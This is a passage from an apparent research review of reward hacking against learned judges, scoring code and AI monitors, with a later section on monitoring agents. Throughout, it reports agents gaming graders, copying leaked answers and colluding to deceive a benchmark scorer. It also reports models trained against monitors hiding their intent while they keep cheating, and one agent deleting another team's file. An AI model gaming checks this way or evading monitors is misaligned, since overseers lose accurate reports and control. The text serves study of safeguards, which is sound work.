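The wrong label would have lowered the system's score by one mark in a single test, but in the search it led to the removal of a rule that the system needed for every other contract with the same problem.

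### Flaws in the judge and flaws around it

Only one of these three searches exploited a language model's poor judgment. In a fourth incident, listed in the table, agents that could open files found the expected answers in saved results from earlier runs and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite. The same system passed 68.1% without access to the files.

| Incident | Where the flaw lay | Would a better judge have prevented it? |
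|---|---|---|
| Rubric replaced by a placeholder | Default rating in the surrounding code | No |
| Explanations full of preferred terms | The judge's taste in wording | Yes |
| Tax rules deleted | Reference label | Only if it could overrule the label |
| Saved answers copied | Access to files | No |

Wahi's catalogue has twelve entries, not the eleven stated in the abstract. By our count, five concern the judge's own judgment, and the other seven involve the scoring code, wrong reference answers, access to the answers, or tuning on too few cases. We can't infer from these counts which kind of failure is most common, because Wahi recorded the entries while doing other work.

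The scoring code could also give good candidates low scores. One new prompt led the system to give correct answers in a slightly different data format, which crashed the scoring program and could reduce the pass rate to 0%. A search can't exploit a fault like that, but it may discard a real improvement because of it.

We need to separate these causes to measure how much search a learned grader can withstand. If a search wins through a default rating of 3, it has found a mistake in a few lines of code, and we still don't know how much search the judge itself can withstand.

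The searches were also short, running for about five rounds each. On a suite of 17 cases, that comes to about 85 cases graded, far fewer than in the training experiments. The flaws probably surfaced so quickly because they were large and because the optimizer saw the failed cases and their verdicts, as well as a total score.

This is one practitioner's uncontrolled report. All the models came from a single family, the pass rates come from single runs, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the systems are private. No search was run both with and without a flaw, so we can't tell from the report how often such searches go wrong or how much each flaw worsened the results.

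Some searches seem to have gone well. On the largest suite, of 100 contract cases, one pass of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 points on the 19 it didn't. Wahi considers this the study's only evidence of general improvement. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and the same kind of judge graded both groups, so a shared bias would have raised both figures.

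### When ordinary code does the scoring

Program searches often don't use a language model as the grader. In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator is usually ordinary code that the search can't change. AlphaEvolve's users still had trouble with reward hacking, where programs raise their score by exploiting the scoring instead of solving the problem.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but gives no count. One program changed what "length" meant for a list, so the evaluator measured the wrong thing. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Many of the mathematicians began with short trial runs, looked for problems, and restarted with a corrected evaluator.

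Giving a search credit for partial progress can also make the score easier to exploit. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, but the score gave the search almost no sign of partial progress. Credit for slicing most of the edges would help, although the participant warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. The development team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions without settling on one.

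Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also used AlphaEvolve for safety research in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They searched for better probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One search tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the starting design's test error and the lowest they thought possible.

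The score that guided the search had suggested more progress than that. Training a probe begins from random values, and some starting values happen to produce a better score. Kramár and colleagues think a large early gain came from selecting for this luck, which can inflate the score even when no program exploits anything. They reduced the problem by training each design several times.

Another of their searches looked for prompts that would get past a model's safeguards, to test the probes on. Some candidates scored well by crashing the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. Counting it as a failure mitigated the problem. This fault closely resembles Wahi's default rating of 3. In both systems, the code gave a missing or unreadable reply a better score than an honest attempt would have earned.

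*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints as an appendix an earlier study that estimated how often code searches raise the score without improving performance on the real task. In these searches, agents repeatedly revised programs after seeing how they ran. Such false gains appeared in 73.8% of searches on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics chips, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. These rates can include lucky measurements and overfitting as well as deliberate tricks, so they are best read as the share of searches whose reported progress was false.

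### How one hacked program spreads

Evolutionary search builds new programs from old ones that scored well, so a single hacked program can affect many later candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this kind of search on circle packing. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best valid total was about 2.636, but in searches with the stronger model and no check for hacks, the highest recorded score was above 10 billion, which no valid program could beat.

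The search divided its programs into five islands of at most five each. It chose 70% of parents from the top fifth by score. If it applied that rule within each island, the top fifth was a single program, so one hacked program could parent about 70% of the island's new candidates. After every 50 programs, the islands copied their highest scorers to their neighbours.

In some runs, a second agent read each program and flagged any that seemed to exploit the evaluator. These flags show how often hacks appeared.

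| Model writing the programs | Could consult earlier attempts | Programs per run | Flagged as hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more, which is plausible but rests on two models, one task and two runs per setting. The agent that checked for hacks also used GPT-5.1-codex-mini, so it might have overlooked tricks typical of that model. But the smaller model never produced an absurd score in the runs without a check.

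The paper argues that a hacked program can take over the population, but it doesn't measure a takeover. It also credits the check with improving the stronger model's results, which its table doesn't support. Without the check, the search still found a valid packing of 2.63599, as good as the best result with the check. Drawing 30% of parents from lower in the ranking may have kept unhacked programs in the population, or the search may have found good packings before hacks became common.

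A hack can also spread by imitation if later prompts display it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

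Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred agents. After an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated, and in experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked "rejected". Cheating also carried over to new problems. When the new record was empty, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their earlier record had also been empty.

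These were teams of agents, not evolutionary searches, but AlphaEvolve and similar systems also put earlier programs into their prompts. Barring a hacked program from becoming a parent may therefore not be enough if later prompts still include it.

Agents have also worked together against a scorer outside planned experiments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

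### Models differ widely

A search presumably finds a hack sooner if its model tries hacks more readily. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of these models, and some of its figures come from Faisal's report on the launch.

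| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between scores mean little. The gap between the highest and lowest scores, however, is far too wide to be noise.

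Gray Swan tested agents on tasks rather than in search loops, so no program kept the highest-scoring attempt and built on it. Its definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a grader. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter in a long search. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, a search would have an even chance of producing at least one cheat within 87 attempts. At 62.8%, the first attempt would probably be a cheat. These calculations aren't forecasts, because real cheating is likely to cluster in certain tasks. A search will also keep a cheat only if it fools the grader, and the tracker's rates don't measure how often that happens.

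### What a controlled experiment would have to vary

None of these reports on prompt and program search compares the same search with and without a known flaw in the grader. An experiment could do this by planting the flaw. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable hacks into coding tasks, so a program can identify cheating without a person or a judge. For a judge that grades prose, the planted flaw could be a fixed score bonus for some feature, as in the training experiments with self-praise.

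Each search would then run against both versions of the grader, with true quality measured independently at regular intervals. Luck and overfitting affect the results with both versions, so a difference in results would come from the flaw. Other parts of the search would have to vary one at a time.

| What to vary | Possible settings | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the flaw | Judge, scoring code, reference labels | Is the learned grader the weak point? |
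| Feedback | Verdict, score, written critique | How much do explanations speed up the exploit? |
| Optimizer's model | Low and high rates of cheating | Do Gray Swan's differences carry over to search? |
| Search method | Evolution, independent samples | Does building on earlier candidates matter, for equal numbers of queries? |
| A planted hacked program | Eligible as a parent, visible in prompts, both, neither | Do hacks spread by selection or by imitation? |

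Such an experiment would need many runs. If a flaw raised the share of searches that end in a hack from 5% to 20%, researchers would need about 75 runs against each version of the grader to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Grading would use nearly all the tokens. In the one optimization pass for which Wahi recorded full figures, writing and reviewing the new prompt took about 15,000 tokens, and running the 100-case evaluation took about 45 million. At that rate, 150 runs of five rounds each would use about 34 billion tokens for a single row of the table. Scoring circle packing would take much less compute, but ordinary code can do it, so we would learn little about how much search a learned judge can withstand.

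## What makes a grader hold up for longer?

Developers can make a grader harder to exploit, vary what it rewards during the search, limit the search, or check the result by other means. In experiments so far, these safeguards mostly delay or reduce the fall in true quality. A stronger judge also limits this fall, as the training runs with medical and scientific rubrics showed, but it doesn't fill gaps in the rubric.

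### Several graders instead of one

An ensemble combines the scores of several graders, so an answer that fools one gains less if the others score it correctly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the choices of a much larger one, whose scores they treated as true quality. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. The combined score was their mean, their lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty when they disagreed.

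Taking the lowest of the five models' scores and penalizing disagreement among them are both pessimistic methods, because an answer scores well only if all five models rate it highly. With either method, true quality did not decline in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, true quality did decline when the scores were simply averaged. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods made the decline smaller, but preventing it also required a small penalty on KL divergence.

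All five models started from the same pretrained model, so they may have shared many blind spots. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. On ordinary test data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But two reward models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 outputs more than half the time. Ensembles of differently pretrained models also led to better outputs than ensembles that shared their pretraining.

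Some errors still survived because every model in the ensemble made them. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, and training for summary quality made them too long.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J graders have errors of equal variance, and the errors of two graders have an average correlation of ρ. Averaging their scores then reduces the error as much as averaging

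J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent graders would. In their tests, four graders were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even a thousand graders would be worth only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned grader, and any mistake by that grader looks like a mistake that all the others share.

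They also proved that, if errors are light-tailed, the ensemble overrates the winner of best-of-n by at most √(2v·log n) on average. Here v measures the spread of the ensemble's error, and the bound leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If four graders are worth 1.5 independent ones, v is 1.5 times smaller than for a single grader, and n can be raised to the power of 1.5 for the same bound. The ensemble then has the same bound at 1,000 draws as a single grader has at 100, whereas four independent graders would have it at 100 million.

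Measured gains are modest too. Afrin and Shihab had a very small model write 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. For 37% of the problems, at least one of the answers was right. Averaging five graders' scores selected a right answer for 10% of the problems, about three percentage points more than a single grader did on average. Using the lowest of the five scores instead got one more problem right, which could easily be chance. Using the lowest score may matter more in a search as long as Coste and colleagues' search.

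Disagreement between graders can't reveal an error they all share. If every grader gives long answers ten extra points, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers deserved those points. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence of quality from outside the scores.

Combining graders from different model families doesn't prevent over-optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for a maths answer was the average confidence of four models from different families, including the model being trained. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy improved only at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

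### Repairs before the search starts

Asking a judge for its reasons before its score takes almost no extra work. A language model writes its reply in order, so reasons that come after the score can only justify it. Wahi tested six versions of the instructions for a code-quality judge on the same 54 directories, and the last version asked for the reasons first.

| Instructions | Exact matches with the reference | Average error |
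|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| Score limits for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rewording the rubric didn't help, and changing the order raised agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%. But 42.6% was the worst version's score. Compared with the original rubric, the gain is three directories out of 54, in single runs, and a model supplied most of the reference ratings. The lower average error makes a real improvement more plausible. However, Wahi didn't run a search against both versions, and a judge that agrees better with the reference isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

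Rewriting a rubric may work better if someone first finds out what it misses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a system that attacks a rubric before any training begins:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that has a deliberate defect but should still meet every criterion.
2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect seriously lowers its quality.
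3. A repair model rewrites the rubric.
4. The program keeps the new rubric if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model approves the changes.

One rubric, for example, gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a repair.

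Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain depended on writing out the flawed answer, since repairs based only on a description of a possible defect reached 71.7%. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came mainly from better criteria.

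When the team trained three models with rubrics from each method, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With one model, a competing method had slightly higher raw win rates but fell behind after corrections for length and style, which suggests that the repaired rubrics rewarded padding less. The tests covered only the finished models, so we can't tell whether quality peaked later in training. The repair method also relies on a language model to confirm each defect, so a missed defect stays in the rubric and a false one may lead to a repair that penalizes good answers.

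### A different part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubrics as written but ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. Tests always use the full rubric.

Dropout makes the reward for a narrow trick less reliable. Suppose one answer gets a ten-point lead from a single criterion, and another gets the same lead from ten criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both leads average five points. But the narrow lead is either ten points or zero, with a standard deviation of 5, while the broad lead has a standard deviation of 1.6. Noise slows learning, so narrow tricks should spread more slowly than broad improvements. The paper presents this explanation as an intuition that its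 experiments don't establish.

GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded its answers to questions from a separate benchmark every 20 steps. Without dropout, the medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for 8-billion-parameter models, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

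| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the peaks but made the later decline smaller. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16 points after its peak, compared with 21 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a late score of 27.7%, slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer.

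The medical gains could be due to chance. The paper reports that dropping half the criteria raised the late score of a 4-billion-parameter medical model from 23.2% to 26.2%. But in a second run with the same dropout rate, the late score was 23.1%, which is no gain. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from one run per setting.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If a rubric states the same requirement in three ways and each has an even chance of being left out, all three disappear only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping whole groups removes the requirement about half the time. Dropping groups raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best distinguish the current answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0%.

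### Limits on the search

Stopping at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did. The science model trained without dropout reached 67.5% near step 200, ten points above the best late average with dropout. But the training judge's score was still rising at that point, so it could not be used to tell when to stop.

A penalty on KL divergence keeps the model near its starting point. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty 20 times as large as with a pessimistic ensemble to keep quality from declining, and the final quality was clearly lower. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the model to move away from its starting point where doing so brings real improvement.

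Capping the number of queries is simple, but the cap must be severe to make much difference to best-of-n. Afrin and Shihab's bound grows with √(log n), so cutting the number of draws from 10,000 to 10 only halves it. It also covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay as well behaved as before, which is doubtful once a search has found a blind spot.

Prompt searches can also limit the size of each change. Wahi's system normally rejects a revision that edits more than two instructions or adds more than one example. Without such limits, an optimizer could write its test cases into the prompt, one narrow rule at a time. Wahi didn't compare different limits, so we don't know how much these helped.

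### A stopping signal from the model itself

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate when to stop without consulting another grader. Their self-internalization gap compares how the model writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. Put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt, as an average log-probability per token.
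3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all the answers.

If the average log-probability is −1.2 with the rubric and −1.5 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the model's output distributions with and without the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. Training should stop when the gap is closest to zero.

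In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from the panel of three stronger models, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it stopped closing partway through, as the panel's scores levelled off or fell.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared stopping rules on medical runs with the weak judge, using models of three sizes. Stopping at the gap's best point gave up at most 0.13% in panel score, while stopping where the training judge's score was highest gave up 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap was therefore an accurate signal for when to stop, but using it made little difference in these runs. It would help much more in a run like the science one that lost 21 points, but nobody has tried it there.

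It's unlikely that the gap closed because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The panel's scores for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the medical run with the weak judge. Longer answers don't explain the result either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

A more serious limitation is that using the gap means assuming the rubric is correct. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. Calculating the gap also requires the model's token probabilities. Developers have to keep earlier versions of the model to return to, because they can recognize a peak only after it has passed.

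### Checks from outside the loop

A frozen holdout can show that a search has overfitted its test cases. Wahi never shows its optimizer the held-out cases and records only their overall pass rate after each round. It raises a warning if the pass rate improves on the training cases but not on the holdout. Most of these holdouts have four to eight cases, so a single case can move the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. Wahi uses no holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

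A holdout doesn't correct the judge's own biases. A judge from another model family may have different biases, or it may share them. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from three companies, and each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Against human experts' labels on other data, the panel members scored only 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy, which is about the same as the strong training judge. Agreement rates and macro-F1 aren't directly comparable, but the panel members probably share errors that people would notice.

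For open-ended work, the result may depend on which outside grader a developer picks. Afrin and Shihab compared two graders from different families and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They recommend combining different kinds of evidence where possible, such as an exact test and a learned judge.

Mechanical checks follow fixed rules, so persuasive text can't sway them. Wahi's system limits edits and examples, scans each revised prompt for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the required output format hasn't changed. A language model then reviews the revision, but its approval can't override a mechanical rejection. Finally, the system runs the usual check that the pass rate hasn't fallen.

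Over about fifty rounds, these safeguards stopped 13 changes or results. Six were revisions that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi counts these six as deterministic rejections, but they depend partly on an LLM judge, which helps decide which cases pass in most of the suites. Three revisions contained forbidden instructions, and two added too many examples. The mechanical check allowed only one example, while the optimizer's instructions allowed three, so a strict rule can also reject work that followed the instructions.

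Sometimes a grader can use a mathematical rule that every valid answer must satisfy. In the circle-packing search of Ishibashi and colleagues, the 26 circles must fit in a square of area 1, so their radii can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. In the runs without a hack-detecting agent, the researchers discarded every score above 3, and the remaining results were as good as those from the runs with the agent. But a hack that reported 2.7, slightly more than the best valid total, would pass this check.

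The hack-detecting agent, which keeps flagged programs from becoming parents, can catch tricks that no fixed rule anticipates, but it uses some of the search's token budget. With the agent on, the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs for the same number of tokens. The weaker model, which had no flagged hacks, reached 2.612 and 2.627 with the agent and 2.636 without it, though part of that difference may be luck. Inspecting only programs that set a new record would use fewer tokens, but hacks that don't set a record could then remain in the pool of parents.

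A canary case is a test that no honest answer can pass, so passing it is evidence of cheating. Wahi discovered the idea by accident, when one case in a contract suite had a faulty reference answer that treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious legal violation. The agents that copied saved answers passed this case, which revealed the copying. Canaries detect leaked answers however the leak happened, but they don't detect an optimizer that exploits a judge's preferences about wording. An agent could also fail a canary on purpose, though Wahi hasn't seen this. The canary probably has to stay out of the score that guides the search, or the optimizer may learn to pass it by flagging full stops.

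### When the safeguard becomes part of the target

The main objection to these safeguards is that a search can learn to satisfy them too. An ensemble or a repaired rubric is still a grader with its own blind spots. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a model blocked from exploiting one flaw soon exploited another.

Wahi raises the same problem about the model that reviews prompt revisions. When the reviewer rejects a revision, the optimizer can try again with the earlier objections in its context, up to three attempts in total. A revision that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only suit that reviewer better. Limiting attempts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

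A check holds up for longer against a search if it runs rarely and reveals little. Suppose a canary runs after each of fifty rounds, and the search ends at the first alarm. The alarm can come after any of the fifty rounds or not at all, which makes 51 possible outcomes, or less than 6 bits of feedback. By the counting argument for reusable holdouts, this feedback can multiply the chance of wrongly passing a candidate by at most 51. If that chance is one in a million for a candidate chosen in advance, it rises to at most about one in 20,000. A single written critique could reveal far more than 6 bits.

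Developers can also search against the final test, by seeing a model fail it, changing the settings and training again. Each repeat reveals a little more about the test and makes it less useful as a check. Withholding the reason for a failure slows this down, but it also makes an honest mistake harder to fix.

The counting argument also holds only if the check is unlikely to pass a bad output at the start, which isn't true if the check shares a blind spot with the training judge. For example, if a search has learned to pad essays for one judge, its first attempt will probably also pass a second judge that scores long essays higher.

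## What follows for monitors that watch AI agents?

A monitor is also a grader, so a search can find its blind spots just as it can find a judge's. But the events a monitor looks for are much rarer than bad essays, and missing one can do far more harm. Developers also act on a monitor's output in ways that don't look like a search.

According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review. In a simple version, the monitor gives each agent run a suspicion score, and any run above a threshold sets off an alarm.

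### Rare events and costly misses

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal agents' coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one per 10,000 runs, set off a moderate alert, and many of those were deliberate tests by OpenAI. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

Rarity makes alarms hard to trust. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

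| Bad runs | Caught, per million runs | False alarms, per million runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) therefore multiplies the share of bad runs a monitor catches by the share of good runs it passes. The product is 0.98 in every row.

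Developers may raise a monitor's alarm threshold if reviewers have to read 10,000 false alarms to find ten real ones. If the suspicion scores of good and bad runs follow normal distributions with the same spread, cutting false alarms from 10,000 per million runs to 100 raises the share of bad runs missed from 1% to about 18%.

The threshold also changes what a search has to achieve. A search against a judge keeps seeking higher scores, which can lead it to the strange outputs at the very top of the ranking. Against a monitor with a threshold of 0.5, lowering the suspicion score from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to avoid an alarm, and lowering it further gains nothing unless someone also uses the score itself.

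The detection rate a monitor needs depends on its purpose. If a single successful attempt would be a disaster, 99% may be too low, because the monitor would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one of fifty independent attempts. If the aim is only to learn that a model misbehaves, 50% may be enough, because the chance of missing all of ten independent attempts is about one in a thousand. Neither calculation holds if the attempts are alike and fall in the same blind spot, since the monitor may then miss them all.

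### How pressure reaches a monitor

Training is the most direct way to put optimization pressure on a monitor. If developers subtract the monitor's suspicion score from an agent's reward, every bad output that gets a low score is reinforced more than it should be. A 300-step run with 256 outputs per step requires 76,800 scores from the monitor.

Keeping a monitor out of an agent's training reward reduces the optimization pressure on the monitor but doesn't remove it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, rates the risk that a main AI system will exploit the learned "helper" models that train or check it. It rates the risk as high when the helper supplies the training signal and low to medium when the helper is only an auditing tool, though it calls these ratings subjective. The main system has no direct incentive to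 fool a tool that never rewards it. But the post argues that "some optimization pressure against the helper will still leak in", for example when developers consult the tool before stopping a training run or changing its settings. It compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set.

In this argument, the developers act as the search loop. They try something, look at the monitor's output, keep what looks good and try again. No one needs to intend to fool the monitor, and the agent doesn't need to know the monitor exists.

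Choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all misbehave in one run per thousand on average, and a perfect monitor watches 1,000 runs of each. Each checkpoint has a 37% chance of setting off no alarms, so about seven of the 20 will probably look clean. A team that picks one of those gains nothing, because that checkpoint misbehaves as often as the others. Watching 3,000 fresh runs of the chosen checkpoint would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one alarm.

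More runs won't help a team find the safer checkpoint if the monitor consistently misses some kinds of misbehavior. Suppose that in 10,000 runs each, checkpoint A misbehaves 20 times and the monitor catches all 20, while checkpoint B misbehaves 50 times and the monitor catches ten. A team that picks the checkpoint with fewer alarms will choose B, however often it repeats the test. The same problem arises when a team compares prompts or models by their alarm counts.

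Developers can also revise a system until the alarms stop. Suppose each revision has a 30% chance of ending some misbehaviour and a 5% chance of only hiding it from the monitor. Otherwise the alarms continue and the team tries again. When the alarms finally stop, the chance that the misbehaviour has really ended is 30/35, or 86%. If the problem is harder and each revision has only a 3% chance of ending it, that chance falls to 3/8, or 38%. The same thing happens when a judge filters answers to hard tasks, because correct answers become scarce but wrong answers that the judge accepts do not.

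These indirect routes carry much less information than training does, which is a good reason to worry about training first. Picking one of 20 checkpoints uses at most 4.3 bits of the monitor's output, and doing so fifty times uses at most 216 bits. But the choices add up over months, and a team that reads the flagged transcripts before each revision learns far more than it would from a count of alarms.

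The FAR.AI post also considers a helper that developers use only once, as a final check. A system that understands its situation and has long-term goals might still have a reason to fool the check. According to the post, fooling it would probably be difficult, because the system might have only partial information about the check's design and couldn't practise against it.

Training could make an agent harder to monitor even if the team never uses the monitor's scores. Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that training a model's final answers to look good may also change its reasoning, because some of the same weights may produce both. That could leave the monitor with less informative reasoning to read.

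How companies build models also affects how easily monitors can watch them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, which were how well it solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Models that predicted text better were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could improve models' control over what their reasoning shows. OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

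### Should developers train against their monitors?

If an agent earns its reward by cheating on a coding test, training will keep reinforcing the cheat unless the reward also depends on the monitor, even when the monitor can detect it. This is one reason to include the monitor in the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also allows that supervising the reasoning directly could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

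The case against training agents on monitors is that an agent may learn to satisfy the monitor without giving up the behaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a little training against a monitor improved a model, but a lot taught it to hide its intent and keep cheating. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi opposes training on monitors and quotes OpenAI's advice against "applying strong optimization pressure directly" to the reasoning of frontier models.

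A small experiment shows why it is hard to know which of the two has happened. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The model could see one test for each problem, and its reward depended on passing it. A program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as cheating. Three monitors qualified for the experiment because they could already tell cheating outputs from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 (0.5 is no better than guessing). Each monitor was then used as part of the training signal in three runs that differed only in random seed.

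With two of the monitors, the median suspicion score was zero at the end of all six runs, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have called every run a success. The share of outputs that cheated was 9%, 13%, 16%, 88%, 93% and 94%. For one of these monitors, the average score was lower in the run with the most cheating (0.020) than in its other two (0.127 and 0.154).

The third monitor failed because Zhou and Tao had tested it at one position in the model's output, but the training program read it at another. Its score was close to zero from the first recorded step, so it penalized almost nothing, and the model cheated in at least 95% of outputs by the end of all three runs.

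Without a monitor, the model cheated in 98% of its outputs, and three of the six runs with a monitor did far better. However, there was only one run without a monitor, and the three better runs might have ended up the same way if the experiment had lasted longer than 120 steps. The monitors and the penalty on KL divergence were also fairly weak. Zhou and Tao mention earlier work in a similar environment in which models became honest when the KL penalty and the monitor's penalty were both strong enough. Training against a monitor can therefore lead to concealment, but it doesn't always do so.

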